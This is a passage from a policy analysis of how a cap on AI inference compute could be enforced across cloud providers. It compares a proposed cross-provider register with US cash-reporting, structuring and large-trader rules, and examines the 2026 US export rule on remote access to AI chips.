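| Metering in the chip | Requires R&D | Not rated |
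| Certificates for each output | Not rated | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowdown or shutdown | Requires R&D in the chip, speculative politically | Deployable through rate limits and account suspension |

In the April paper, workload classification means telling types of job apart by signals such as power and network traffic, while in the September paper it means recording which of a model's internal experts handled a request. Those records could show whether a customer was writing code or asking for facts, but would give little information about whether the customer was splitting agents across providers.

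Of the 20 mechanisms in the September paper, 15 are rated deployable, which means only that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, often for billing or preventing abuse. To assess how well the mechanisms would withstand attempts to defeat them, Ansari considered adversaries at three levels of capability in each of four roles: the developer who trains a model, the deployer who runs it, the user who sends it requests, and the fine-tuner who modifies it.

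An operator that splits an agent across providers is a user when it buys answers through an API and a deployer when it runs its own models on rented chips. The two roles have very different ratings.

| Capability of the adversary | Mechanisms rated adequate against a user | Mechanisms rated adequate against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Medium | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| High (a state, for example) | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

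An operator that can afford large shares from several providers is unlikely to be at the lowest capability level. Only two mechanisms hold up against a medium-level deployer, and neither counts operations: running the model in protected hardware that can prove what it ran, and signing the model's calls to outside tools. The scores against users are also misleadingly high for tracking computing use, because several of the mechanisms, such as filters for harmful output, are unrelated to it.

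Ansari rates rate limits comparatively well, judging them at least partly effective even against a state because an adversary who wants to work at commercial scale still has to use a platform that enforces them. An existing rate limit is in effect a small per-account cap, so it has the same weakness as a per-provider cap if an operator can use several accounts.

These ratings are one researcher's judgments. A second person independently checked seven of the September paper's readiness ratings, agreed on five and differed slightly on the other two. Nobody repeated the ratings of performance against adversaries, so those are better evidence of where the weaknesses are than of how large they are.

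### Privacy and cost

Customers have good reasons not to want a cloud company watching their work. AI companies keep trade secrets on rented machines, and many of their users send personal information. Egan and Heim cite the 2016 dispute in which Apple resisted the FBI over access to a locked phone as a sign of how strongly technology companies can react. They argue that a provider needs only chip-hours and similar totals, which it already collects for billing. Heim and colleagues would limit disclosure further by having providers report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

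An API seller could enforce a per-provider cap using token totals, without reading any prompts. Finding the parts of an agent split across providers would require more intrusive evidence, such as the content of prompts or where the answers are sent. Ansari's September paper argues that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and that it is not settled whether existing privacy laws allow it. A cap on the whole agent would therefore be harder to reconcile with privacy than a per-provider cap.

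Reporting on foreign customers also raises a privacy problem. Europe's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the customer's own government, if it is an ally, which would then share some of the information with the US government.

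Rules like those for banks can be expensive to follow. Egan and Heim cite estimates that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. They expect know-your-customer (KYC) regulation for computing to be much cheaper because it would apply only to the few customers training models on the scale of GPT-4, each at an estimated cost of $50 million or more. The companies that serve such customers can afford the checks.

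At 10^20 FLOP/s that argument would be even stronger for inference, since a share would cost about $1.7 billion a year. At 10^17 FLOP/s a share would cost about $1.7 million, which many ordinary businesses can afford, and there would be far more customers to check. Egan and Heim suggest light checks for all cloud customers and thorough checks only above a threshold. An operator who had split an agent to stay below the cap would get only the light check, unless thorough checks began at a warning level well below the cap.

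## Matching records across providers

No single provider can tell that the part it runs belongs to a larger agent, but several providers' combined records might show it. A regulator could collect those records in a central register, add up what each customer runs across providers, and investigate customers whose totals exceed the cap. No such register seems to exist for computing. The best comparison is US finance, where authorities have spent decades trying to stop people from splitting cash transactions to avoid having them reported.

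### What the register would hold

To add shares together, a regulator has to know that they belong to the same customer. Names are unreliable because one company can appear under slightly different names in different providers' records. Each customer would need to use the same identifier with every provider. The tax number that Egan and Heim include in their identity checks could serve for domestic companies, but foreign ones would need an equivalent.

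The register would also need the beneficial owners, because one owner can control several companies with different numbers. In 2023, Egan and Heim expected a new US reporting rule to make this information easy to obtain. According to *Illicit Finance* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Treasury began requiring some companies to report their owners in 2024 and gave six law enforcement agencies access to the data, but exempted domestic companies in 2025. GAO warns that state rules on ownership vary in scope and that the Treasury has not acted to fill the resulting gaps. A compute regulator would therefore probably have to collect owners' names through the providers.

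Each record needs a time as well as an amount, because the cap limits a rate. Suppose a customer runs 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s with one provider in the morning and the same with another in the afternoon. The customer never exceeds a cap of 10^20, but if providers reported only monthly peaks, the register would show 1.6 × 10^20. Monthly averages can hide breaches. An agent that runs at 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s for one day in thirty, divided equally among three providers, has a combined average of only 10^19 over the month. Hourly totals would avoid most errors of both kinds, and providers that bill by the chip-hour already have similar data.

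### Where reporting has to start

If providers report only customers who exceed the cap, the register will contain no split agents, because an operator splits an agent to keep every share below the cap. The table shows what would happen with the market-analysis agent, whose instances A, B and C run at 6, 5 and 1 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

| Reporting starts at (FLOP/s) | Shares reported | Total in the register (FLOP/s) |
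|---|---|---|
| 10^20 (the cap) | None | 0 |
| 8 × 10^19 | None | 0 |
| 5 × 10^19 | A and B | 1.1 × 10^20 |
| 10^19 | A, B and C | 1.2 × 10^20 |

Setting the reporting threshold at half the cap works here only because the operator divided the agent unevenly. Three equal shares of 4 × 10^19 would all have fallen below the threshold.

More generally, let L be the cap, f the level at which reporting starts, and k the number of providers that hold unreported shares. An operator can keep its reported shares at L in total and add k shares just under f, so the most it can run without showing a total above the cap is just under

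L + k × f

If f is half the cap, two unreported shares are enough to double the cap. If f is a hundredth of the cap, ten providers add only 10%, and doubling the cap takes 100 providers, about half of the 209 that SemiAnalysis counted.

A register is much easier to justify when the cap is high. Aguirre's reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s is a hundredth of his cap. Renting that much computing costs about $17 million a year, so the register would cover a fairly small number of large customers. But if the cap fell to 10^18 FLOP/s and the threshold stayed at a hundredth of it, providers would have to report anyone using two B200 chips, which cost about $170,000 a year to rent.

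Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, propose a less demanding scheme for training. Providers would share information about customers approaching the threshold, and the US government would collect totals for each region every six months. The shared information would catch an operator who fills each share almost to the limit, but not one who uses more providers and smaller shares. The regional totals might show that small rentals were growing suspiciously fast in one country, but not who was behind them.

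### Cash reports

US banks have had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day since 1972. In 1987, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the Treasury added a rule that a bank must add up the cash it knows one person has deposited in a business day, including at different branches, and do the same for withdrawals. If the bank knows that someone deposited $6,000 at one branch and $5,000 at another that day, it must therefore report $11,000.

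The rule applies within each institution, so if the customer takes the $6,000 to one bank and the $5,000 to another, neither bank has to file a cash report. The equivalent for inference caps is a per-provider count.

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the cash reports, received 21.5 million in fiscal 2025, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to access only 5.4% of the 167 million reports from fiscal 2014 to 2023, although some agencies also use copies in their own systems. Yet GAO estimated that 96% of the agencies with direct access used the reports and that 91% considered them important.

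These findings are compatible because investigators mostly use the reports to look up people they already suspect. The reports rarely start a case. Of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal division opened in fiscal 2025, 11.7% originated from a report to FinCEN, and 9.2% of those, or about 1% of all new investigations, came from a cash report. A compute register might likewise help investigators confirm suspicions but rarely lead them to new suspects.

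The $10,000 threshold for cash reports has never been adjusted for inflation, which would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023. GAO calculated that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have removed at least 90% of the reports each year since 2014. The *STREAMLINE Act*, a Senate Banking Committee bill, would raise the threshold to $30,000, and *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) describes similar pressure in July. However, according to the IRS, the median amounts in the cash reports that its criminal investigators used were between $12,000 and $12,543, so a $30,000 threshold would have eliminated more than half of those reports.

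A fixed reporting level for computing would become outdated much faster. A customer at a tenth of that level would reach it in about two and a half years if its use grew 2.6-fold a year, as fast as the world's 8-bit computing capacity.

### The crime of structuring

Because the aggregation rule applies only within each bank, US law also makes it a crime to divide transactions to avoid reports. The U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, an archived manual for prosecutors, explains that courts in several parts of the country had not treated this as a crime, which made it hard to prosecute people who laundered drug money. Congress created the offense in 1986 and amended it in the 2001 PATRIOT Act, which Egan and Heim mistakenly give as its origin.

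The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (section 5324 of title 31) covers transactions with "one or more domestic financial institutions", so using several banks is no defense. It also covers attempts and people who assist. Offenders face up to five years in prison, or up to ten if they also break another federal law or are involved in a pattern of illegal activity worth more than $100,000 in a year.

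The prosecution must prove that the defendant acted "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the prosecution also had to prove the defendant knew that structuring itself was illegal. Prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, and people already convicted challenged their convictions. Congress removed the extra requirement later that year.

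A similar offense would matter most under a per-provider cap, which allows the split market-analysis agent. If the law also prohibited dividing an agent to evade the cap, the same arrangement would be illegal for an operator trying to get around the limit but legal for one that only wanted a backup. Under a cap on the whole agent, exceeding the limit is already a violation, but the offense would help against attempts to exceed it and against resellers who knowingly assist.

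A prosecutor could try to prove purpose with internal messages, or with records showing that each provider's share of the work shrank whenever the cap was lowered. But nobody would look for such evidence until someone suspected the operator. The few figures on prosecution are also a reason for caution. TRAC's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a page of federal court data, shows only four convictions in fiscal 2026. That count is probably incomplete, and prosecutors may often rely on other charges.

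### Suspicion and sharing between banks

Banks must also file a suspicious-activity report when a transaction may involve a crime, including when a customer seems to be structuring. They filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports of all kinds in fiscal 2025. According to GAO, institutions reported more than 900,000 structuring activities in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. Agencies accessed structuring reports through FinCEN's portal more than 450,000 times a year from 2019 to 2022.

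Many of the officials GAO interviewed thought the cash rule was valuable partly because criminals change their behavior in noticeable ways to avoid it. Someone who deposits $9,500 every few days looks odd to a single bank. A compute customer who stays at 95% of the cap for months might look odd to a single provider, but one who uses 30% of the cap at each of four providers would not.

Section 314(b) of the PATRIOT Act protects banks and other registered institutions from liability when they share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. More than 7,200 institutions had registered by fiscal 2025, but only about 1,690 mentioned such sharing in a suspicious-activity report that year. They did so in roughly 65,480 reports, or 1.4% of the total. Sharing may be more common than this, since some exchanges presumably clear the customer and lead to no report.

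In June 2026, FinCEN issued a fact sheet to encourage more sharing. It confirmed that banks may share in real time and that the protection covers fraud, as McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026) recounts. Banks still may not reveal that a suspicious-activity report exists, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*.

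A related program is compulsory and seems to get more use. Under section 314(a), an investigator with credible evidence can have FinCEN ask banks across the country whether they hold accounts for a suspect. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN sent requests about 6,883 subjects to 13,887 institutions and received 64,259 positive responses, about nine per subject. Matching across institutions can evidently work on a large scale once an investigator has a name. A compute regulator could similarly ask a couple of hundred providers about one suspected operator without building a permanent register, but this would not find operators whom nobody suspects.

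### The large-trader number

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, has a system closer to the proposed register. Its Rule 13h-1, adopted in 2011, requires anyone whose stock trading reaches 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month, to register as a large trader. The totals cover every broker the trader uses and every company through which it controls trading. The SEC issues the trader an identification number, which the trader must give to all its brokers. The brokers attach the number to their records, which they supply to the SEC on request.

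Traders add up their own trades across brokers, which makes sense because only they know about all their accounts. Someone who trades $15 million in a day through each of two brokers is a large trader, though neither broker could tell from its own records. Brokers have to watch for customers who appear to have avoided registration, but like compute providers, they see only the activity that goes through them. There don't seem to be public figures on how many traders should have registered and didn't, so it is hard to say how well the system works against dishonest ones.

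For computing, an operator would register once its combined use passed the reporting level, then give its registration number to every provider. Matching the records of honest operators would be nearly automatic. Withholding the number would be an offense easier to prove than structuring, because prosecutors could compare the operator's total use with the registration rule and would not need evidence of why it used several providers.

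### Where the comparison fails

Computation is harder to add up than money. Two shares of 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s make one agent of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s only if the agent's parts use one another's results, whereas two deposits of $6,000 by one person total $12,000 however the person uses the money.

The cash rule also lets someone openly deposit $50,000 as long as the deposit is reported, so most honest people have no reason to divide their deposits. An inference cap restricts the activity itself, which would tempt otherwise law-abiding companies to split their agents across providers. Investigators usually consult cash reports when they already have a suspect from another crime, such as fraud or drug trafficking, but an agent that runs too fast may have no victim to complain.

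A compute regulator would have the advantage of far fewer firms to supervise. About 335,000 institutions and other filers send reports to FinCEN, over a thousand times the number of compute providers that SemiAnalysis found. Even in banking, the ten largest filers produced about 45% of suspicious-activity reports in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*. A compute regulator could supervise most of the market by working closely with a few large clouds, though an evader might use smaller ones.

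### Four hard cases

Suppose a firm runs a customer-service model on three clouds so the service survives if one fails. Each cloud handles 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so the register lists a total of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s for the firm. The copies answer different customers, so they count as separate systems and the firm is well within the cap. It could demonstrate this by showing how it routes requests.

If the firm instead rents 9 × 10^19 FLOP/s from each of two clouds and keeps one idle as a backup, a register of rented chips would show 1.8 × 10^20. Hourly records of actual use would show half that, except perhaps in the hour when the firm switched clouds.

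Two subsidiaries of one company that use the same model are harder to judge. Banks face a similar problem, and FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) tells them to presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if they have the same owner. A bank can set the presumption aside if, for example, the businesses share staff and an address, or repeatedly pay each other's expenses. In FinCEN's example, two companies that aren't independent deposit $6,000 and $5,000 on the same day, and the bank reports the total of $11,000.

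Sharing a model is weak evidence that two subsidiaries run one agent, since thousands of unrelated companies use the same models. Stronger evidence would be one orchestrator assigning work to both, or one subsidiary's agent regularly reading the other's results. A provider can't see this as easily as a bank can see a shared address. A compute register would probably be safer if it reversed FinCEN's presumption above the reporting level, by counting the compute of companies with a common owner together until they show that their systems are separate. Large groups with many independent businesses would often have to show this.

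A contractor may run part of a client's project under its own account. Cash reports record both the person who makes a transaction and the person who benefits from it, and a compute register could likewise record both the account holder and the client. If a contractor runs 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s for each of five unrelated clients, adding by account holder gives 1.5 × 10^20 and a false alarm. Adding by client avoids this, and also reveals when a client has hired five contractors to run one agent. But only the contractor knows whom it is working for, so the law would have to require it to declare its clients.

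Aguirre's definition is most awkward when unrelated firms' agents trade messages. Suppose a buyer's agent running at 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s negotiates with a seller's agent running at 6 × 10^19. If all the seller's computation could have changed its offer, the buyer's next output has a combined rate of 1.3 × 10^20, above the cap. If the seller's agent is conducting 1,000 negotiations and uses a thousandth of its computation for this one, the combined rate is only about 7.006 × 10^19. Whether the buyer is within the law may therefore depend on how the seller's software works.

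A register that added shares by owner would never combine these two firms. That seems right for ordinary trade, but it would also count two companies separately if they had agreed to run one agent jointly. A reasonable compromise would be to combine computing that is under common control or an agreement to pursue a common task, but not computing that is linked only by messages between parties with separate aims. That is narrower than Aguirre's definition, and courts would have to decide what counts as a common task.

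### False alarms

The hard cases matter because lawful customers would vastly outnumber evaders. Here is an example with invented numbers. Out of 100,000 customers, 10 are illegally splitting an agent. A test based on the register correctly flags 90% of the splitters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 9 splitters and about 1,000 innocent customers (1% of 99,990). The probability that a flagged customer is a splitter is

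9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

If an investigator spent two working days on each flag, checking them all would take about 2,000 days, or roughly nine people working for a year, to find nine splitters. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave 100 innocent customers flagged and raise the probability that a flagged customer is a splitter to about 8%.

Narrowing the group first would help more. Suppose only 500 of the 100,000 customers, including all ten splitters, have combined totals above the cap. The same test would then flag 9 splitters and about 5 innocent companies. There would probably be more false alarms than that, because large companies that use several clouds resemble splitters more than the average customer does. If the false-alarm rate in this group were 20%, the test would flag 98 innocent companies along with the 9 splitters, which is still manageable.

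The improvement depends on the identifiers, because a splitter that rents through companies the regulator can't connect never enters the group of 500. Nobody has measured the detection rate of such a test for computing, so the 90% is also a guess.

### Provider consortia and private matching

Providers could do some of the matching themselves. The January 2024 US proposal on identifying foreign cloud customers invited alternatives, including a consortium of providers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a project with the Cyber Threat Alliance to work out what such a consortium should look like. The project is aimed at foreign hackers, who open cloud accounts, use them briefly and abandon them before anyone can investigate. A large split agent needs substantial capacity for as long as it runs, so a consortium would have more time to find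 it.

A consortium would be quicker to set up than a government register, and its members understand their own records. But if membership is voluntary, an evader can choose providers that haven't joined. The low use of voluntary sharing among banks suggests that legal permission alone would not be enough to get providers to share records.

Heim and Egan suggest that providers could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that finds the entries two lists have in common without revealing the rest. In one version, a public formula turns each customer's identifier into a number h. Provider P chooses a secret number a and sends Q the value h^a for each of its customers. Provider Q chooses a secret number b and sends P the value h^b for each of its own. Each provider then raises the numbers it received to the power of its own secret number. A customer on both lists appears as h^(ab)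 in both sets of results, while other customers' numbers have no match. The arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a huge prime number, which makes it impractical to work backwards to the identifiers.

The basic method shows that P and Q have a customer in common, but not how much that customer uses. Cryptographers have extended it to add up encrypted amounts as well. It has other limits that matter here:

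- Identifiers must match exactly, so two subsidiaries with different numbers stay unconnected unless their entries also include the parent company.
- A dishonest provider could put companies on its list that aren't its customers, to find out whether they buy from a competitor.
- Matching 209 providers two at a time would take 21,736 comparisons, so a central party would probably have to coordinate the process.

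Private matching also can't find customers who are not on the lists. If providers list only customers near the threshold, matching will miss those with a small share at each provider, just as an ordinary register would.

### Antitrust and confidentiality

US antitrust law may restrict what compute providers can tell one another, because they are competitors. A shared list of how much each customer buys from each provider would help them divide up customers or coordinate prices. Egan and Heim respond that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission have said a well-designed scheme for sharing cyber-threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because a customer's spending is much more commercially sensitive than the details of a cyberattack.

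Heim and Egan have a stronger answer, in which information flows only from providers to the government, so no provider learns anything about its competitors' customers. Congress could also give explicit legal protection to the sharing that a register needs, much as section 314(b) does for banks.

With one-way reporting, the government would have to keep the records confidential. An hourly record of every large AI customer's computing would show when a company was launching a product or running short of money, and spies and hackers would want it. Access to such records also tends to be broad. In fiscal 2025, 464 agencies could search FinCEN's reports through its search tool, and there were more than 63.9 million searches of the data by all routes. Heim and colleagues reply that governments already require private companies to keep sensitive records for public purposes, as airlines do with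 passengers and some telephone companies do with calls. Those examples show that such duties are politically possible, but not that the records are safe. Local law may also prohibit a provider abroad from sending its records.

The register could hold less than a full history if providers reported only a range for each hour, such as 10% to 50% of the cap or 50% to 100%, and kept the exact figures themselves. For the market-analysis agent, A and B would report the upper range and C the lower one. The total would be at least 50% + 50% + 10%, or 110% of the cap, which would be enough for the regulator to ask the three providers for details. If an agent instead used 40% of the cap at each provider, all three would report the lower range, and the minimum total would be only 30%. The regulator would need narrower ranges to catch this, which would reveal more about every honest customer.

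## The 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips

A US export control that took effect on November 19, 2026, seems to be the existing law closest to a threshold on rented AI computing. It requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center that supplies more than a set amount of computing to companies from China or about 20 other countries.

The rule is not an inference cap. It counts the chips that customers can use, not the operations those chips perform. It also puts no limit on customers from the rest of the world, and a data center with a license may exceed the threshold. But the drafters had to decide which rented chips to add together, and anyone writing an inference cap would have to make the same decision.

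### Renting what a company could not buy

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in May 2026 that a license requirement dating from 2023 covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries in any country. A Chinese firm's Singapore office therefore needed a license to receive the chips, just as its head office did.

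Neither office needed a license to rent the chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this gap to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that its export regulations don't cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. The Bureau reaffirmed that position in 2014. It also took the view that a company that let foreigners use a program on a US server was not exporting the program if they couldn't download it. A Chinese company could thus use chips in a Malaysian data center, because only data crossed the border.

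Renting was most useful for the newest chips. Under a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews license applications for exports to China case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000, as it is for Nvidia's H200. The B200 has a TPP of about 40,000, so it doesn't qualify for that review.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the new rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years, but he named no company in his statement (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips. The older rules would have barred Megaspeed from handing the chips themselves to Chinese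 companies without a license, but generally not from renting out time on them.

### Who needs a license

The new rule does not declare cloud computing an export. It regulates the chips, according to what the data center will do with them. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains, anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a license if they have "knowledge" of a certain use. That use is in a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters in Macau or in "Country Group D:5". The group consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The Bureau decides on applications case by case. (Readers of the rule will find "Super Intelligence" where they expect "Artificial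 Intelligence", because a recent executive order changed the term.)

The export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable. An investigator can infer that awareness from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts, so a chip seller can't protect itself by never asking whom a data center serves. The Bureau expects sellers and data centers to investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership or control from the listed countries.

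The duty also depends on the customer's parent companies. If a Singapore company belongs to a Cayman Islands company that belongs to a group headquartered in Shanghai, the rule treats the Singapore company as Chinese. The rule does not seem to treat a company as Chinese if it has Chinese founders but its real headquarters and ultimate parent are in Singapore.

If an operator in Japan installs 2,000 B200s for local banks and a year later rents 400 of them to a Chinese company, the operator itself then needs a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even if the operator had no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the requirement, because the usual exemption for small amounts of US content is unavailable.

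Data centers that were already supplying this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to a business that needs each new generation of chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. An operator that installed its chips while the 2009 opinion was still the Bureau's position could argue that it broke no rule.

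The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users. A data center that relies on this exemption has to know what the customer is using the chips for. Outside signals may not be enough to tell, because recommender systems also perform inference, as AI agents do.

The rule also seems not to cover chips that never left the United States, because nobody has exported them. If so, a Chinese company could still rent computing from a data center in Virginia without triggering the new license requirement.

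A separate part of the rule addresses the risk that chips will be passed on by requiring licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. According to Stan, companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file the required monthly reports.

### How much computing the threshold allows

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. In 8-bit arithmetic, that is

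12,000,000 / 8 = 1,500,000 trillion operations per second, or 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

In the 16-bit arithmetic that Aguirre uses, it is 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of his proposed cap.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16,000 | 750 |
| B200 | 40,000 | 300 |
| GB300 (4-bit speed) | 60,000 | 200 |

An earlier US rule provides a check on these figures. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, that rule would have given many countries a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips. That is 15,800 TPP per chip, almost exactly the figure for an H100.

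At November's price of $9.52 per chip per hour, renting 300 B200s costs about $25 million a year. That many chips provide a modest amount of computing for training. If they ran at 40% of their peak speed for 90 days, they would perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is half of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and well below what the leading models of 2025 needed.

The same chips can support a large agent. Running at 60% of peak speed, they could process up to 9 million tokens a second, assuming the roughly 10^11 FLOP per token that Epoch AI's figures imply for Kimi K2.6. That is more than a third of the rate at which Meta's 85,000 employees were using AI. Staying under the threshold therefore limits a company's ability to develop new models much more than its ability to use existing ones. This fits the Bureau's summary, which emphasizes the training of advanced models, but the Bureau also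 says it wants to stop the listed countries' companies from running them.

The threshold is based on capacity, so it is easy to check from a list of chips. It is harder to apply to a model API, where thousands of customers share the same machines. The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so it may well apply to a Chinese company that buys answers from a model in a foreign data center. But someone would have to decide what fraction of the data center's TPP to assign to that company.

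### Which data centers count together

Computing counts toward the threshold if it is in a single data center or spread across "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster, data centers are linked if a network lets them pool their resources, share work and keep copies of the same data, so that they operate as "a unified whole". A digital link between them can be enough. This is the law firm's paraphrase, and a close case would depend on the regulation's exact wording.

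Some pairs of sites would clearly qualify. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial system that joins two data centers 83 km apart with 12 strands of optical fiber and presents them to customers as one cluster. If two foreign sites joined this way each supplied a Chinese company with 200 B200s, neither would exceed the threshold alone, but together they would supply 16 million TPP.

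Common ownership alone doesn't seem to be enough for the rule to add data centers together. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to assess whether the rule might combine them, and to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. An operator with five data centers that share nothing could apparently supply almost 12 million TPP at each. In this respect the rule is weaker than a per-provider cap, which would add up all five. Separating sites would be harder for the largest clouds, because many of their services balance workloads and replicate data between sites.

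The test suits training better than agents. Sites that train one model together need a close connection, which their operators usually know about, whereas sub-agents can exchange text over the ordinary internet.

### One customer, several operators

Suppose a Chinese company wants 750 B200s (30 million TPP) for one agent. The table shows how the rule would probably apply to five ways of renting them abroad, assuming the data centers have no other customers from the listed countries.

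| Arrangement | Highest total that counts (TPP) | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| All in one data center | 30 million | Yes |
| Three data centers run as one cluster, 10 million each | 30 million | Yes |
| Three separate data centers with one owner, 10 million each | 10 million | Probably not |
| Three unaffiliated operators, 10 million each | 10 million | Probably not |
| Three resellers in the same data center, 10 million each | 30 million | Yes, if the operator knows who the customers are |

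The rule handles resellers fairly well. It adds their customers' computing together, because all the chips are in one building and indirect access counts.

Facilities run by three unaffiliated operators, by contrast, are hard to call a unified whole under Morrison Foerster's description. They don't share resources with one another, and most of their customers have nothing to do with the agent. Only the customer's own software connects them, by sending tasks to each site and collecting the answers.

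I think the narrower reading, under which a customer's software can't link data centers, is more likely. Otherwise an operator's duties would depend on something it can't observe, since any two data centers on the internet could become linked without either owner knowing. But a regulator who wanted to stop this kind of splitting would have reason to press the broader reading. The customer's orchestrator might send each task to whichever site is least busy and keep a copy of the agent's files at all three. From the customer's point of view, the sites would then be balancing workloads and replicating data, and the reference to digital links suggests that the Bureau did not want to require a private cable.

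Even on the broader reading, each operator would need to know about the link. An operator that merely rents out 250 chips normally doesn't know about it. That would change if the customer mentioned the other two contracts, and it might change if the operator chose to ignore obvious signs of them.

The export regulations also contain a general ban on acting with intent to evade them. This might apply to a customer that divided its rentals only to stay below the threshold, much as the law on structuring applies to people who divide their deposits. But the customer could answer that the rule permits rentals below 12 million TPP. Unlike the structuring law, the general ban doesn't mention dividing a transaction among several institutions.

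#### One customer's computing or everyone's

It is also unclear whose use counts toward the threshold. In one passage the Bureau refers to computing supplied to "an entity" from the listed countries, and in another to "companies". Suppose five unrelated Chinese firms each rent 3 million TPP in the same data center. None is near the threshold if the rule counts each firm separately, but if it counts them together, the total is 15 million TPP and the data center needs a license.

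On the more lenient reading, a company trying to split an agent that runs at 10^20 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic would need at least 67 unlinked data centers, each supplying up to 300 B200s. For an agent of 10^19 FLOP/s, seven would be enough. If the limit applied to all Chinese customers together, the company would need more sites, because other firms would already have taken part of the allowance at many of them.

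### A rule that counted by recipient

An earlier US rule included a limit that counted computing power across all sellers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have controlled exports of advanced chips to most of the world, with an exception for small purchases. According to PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*, the exception allowed a recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, from all exporters combined. The recipient had to provide a certification before shipment.

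If the 2026 rule had counted rentals in the same way, the Chinese company with three operators would have been counted as renting 30 million TPP, and splitting the contracts would not have helped it. But each operator would still have been unable to see the other two contracts, so the count would have depended on what the company declared.

A purchase limit is easier to administer than a rental limit because chip shipments leave records, while a customer can start and stop renting within a day. The Bureau never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so nobody knows how well its count would have worked. The 2026 rule formally rescinds most of the earlier rule.

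### What could still change

The Bureau issued the measure as an interim final rule, which takes effect first and can be revised after public comment. Comments are due by January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up computing as two of the main issues companies should consider raising. Industry will presumably ask for a narrower, or at least clearer, definition of linked data centers. A clearer definition would help honest operators, but evaders would also learn from it exactly how separate their sites have to be.

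In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the Bureau issue a rule it had not written itself.

In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control remote access to restricted technology. The department could then regulate the rental of chips directly, without having to tie a license to their export or transfer. It would still have to decide whether to add up computing by building, provider or customer.

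## Gaps between countries with and without caps

No country seems to have an inference cap yet, so an operator can run an agent at any speed almost anywhere. The fourth premise, that some countries have no cap, will matter only after some large countries adopt one. Whether an evader could then use the countries without caps depends on how much computing capacity those countries host and how far the capped countries' laws extend abroad.

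### Where the computing is

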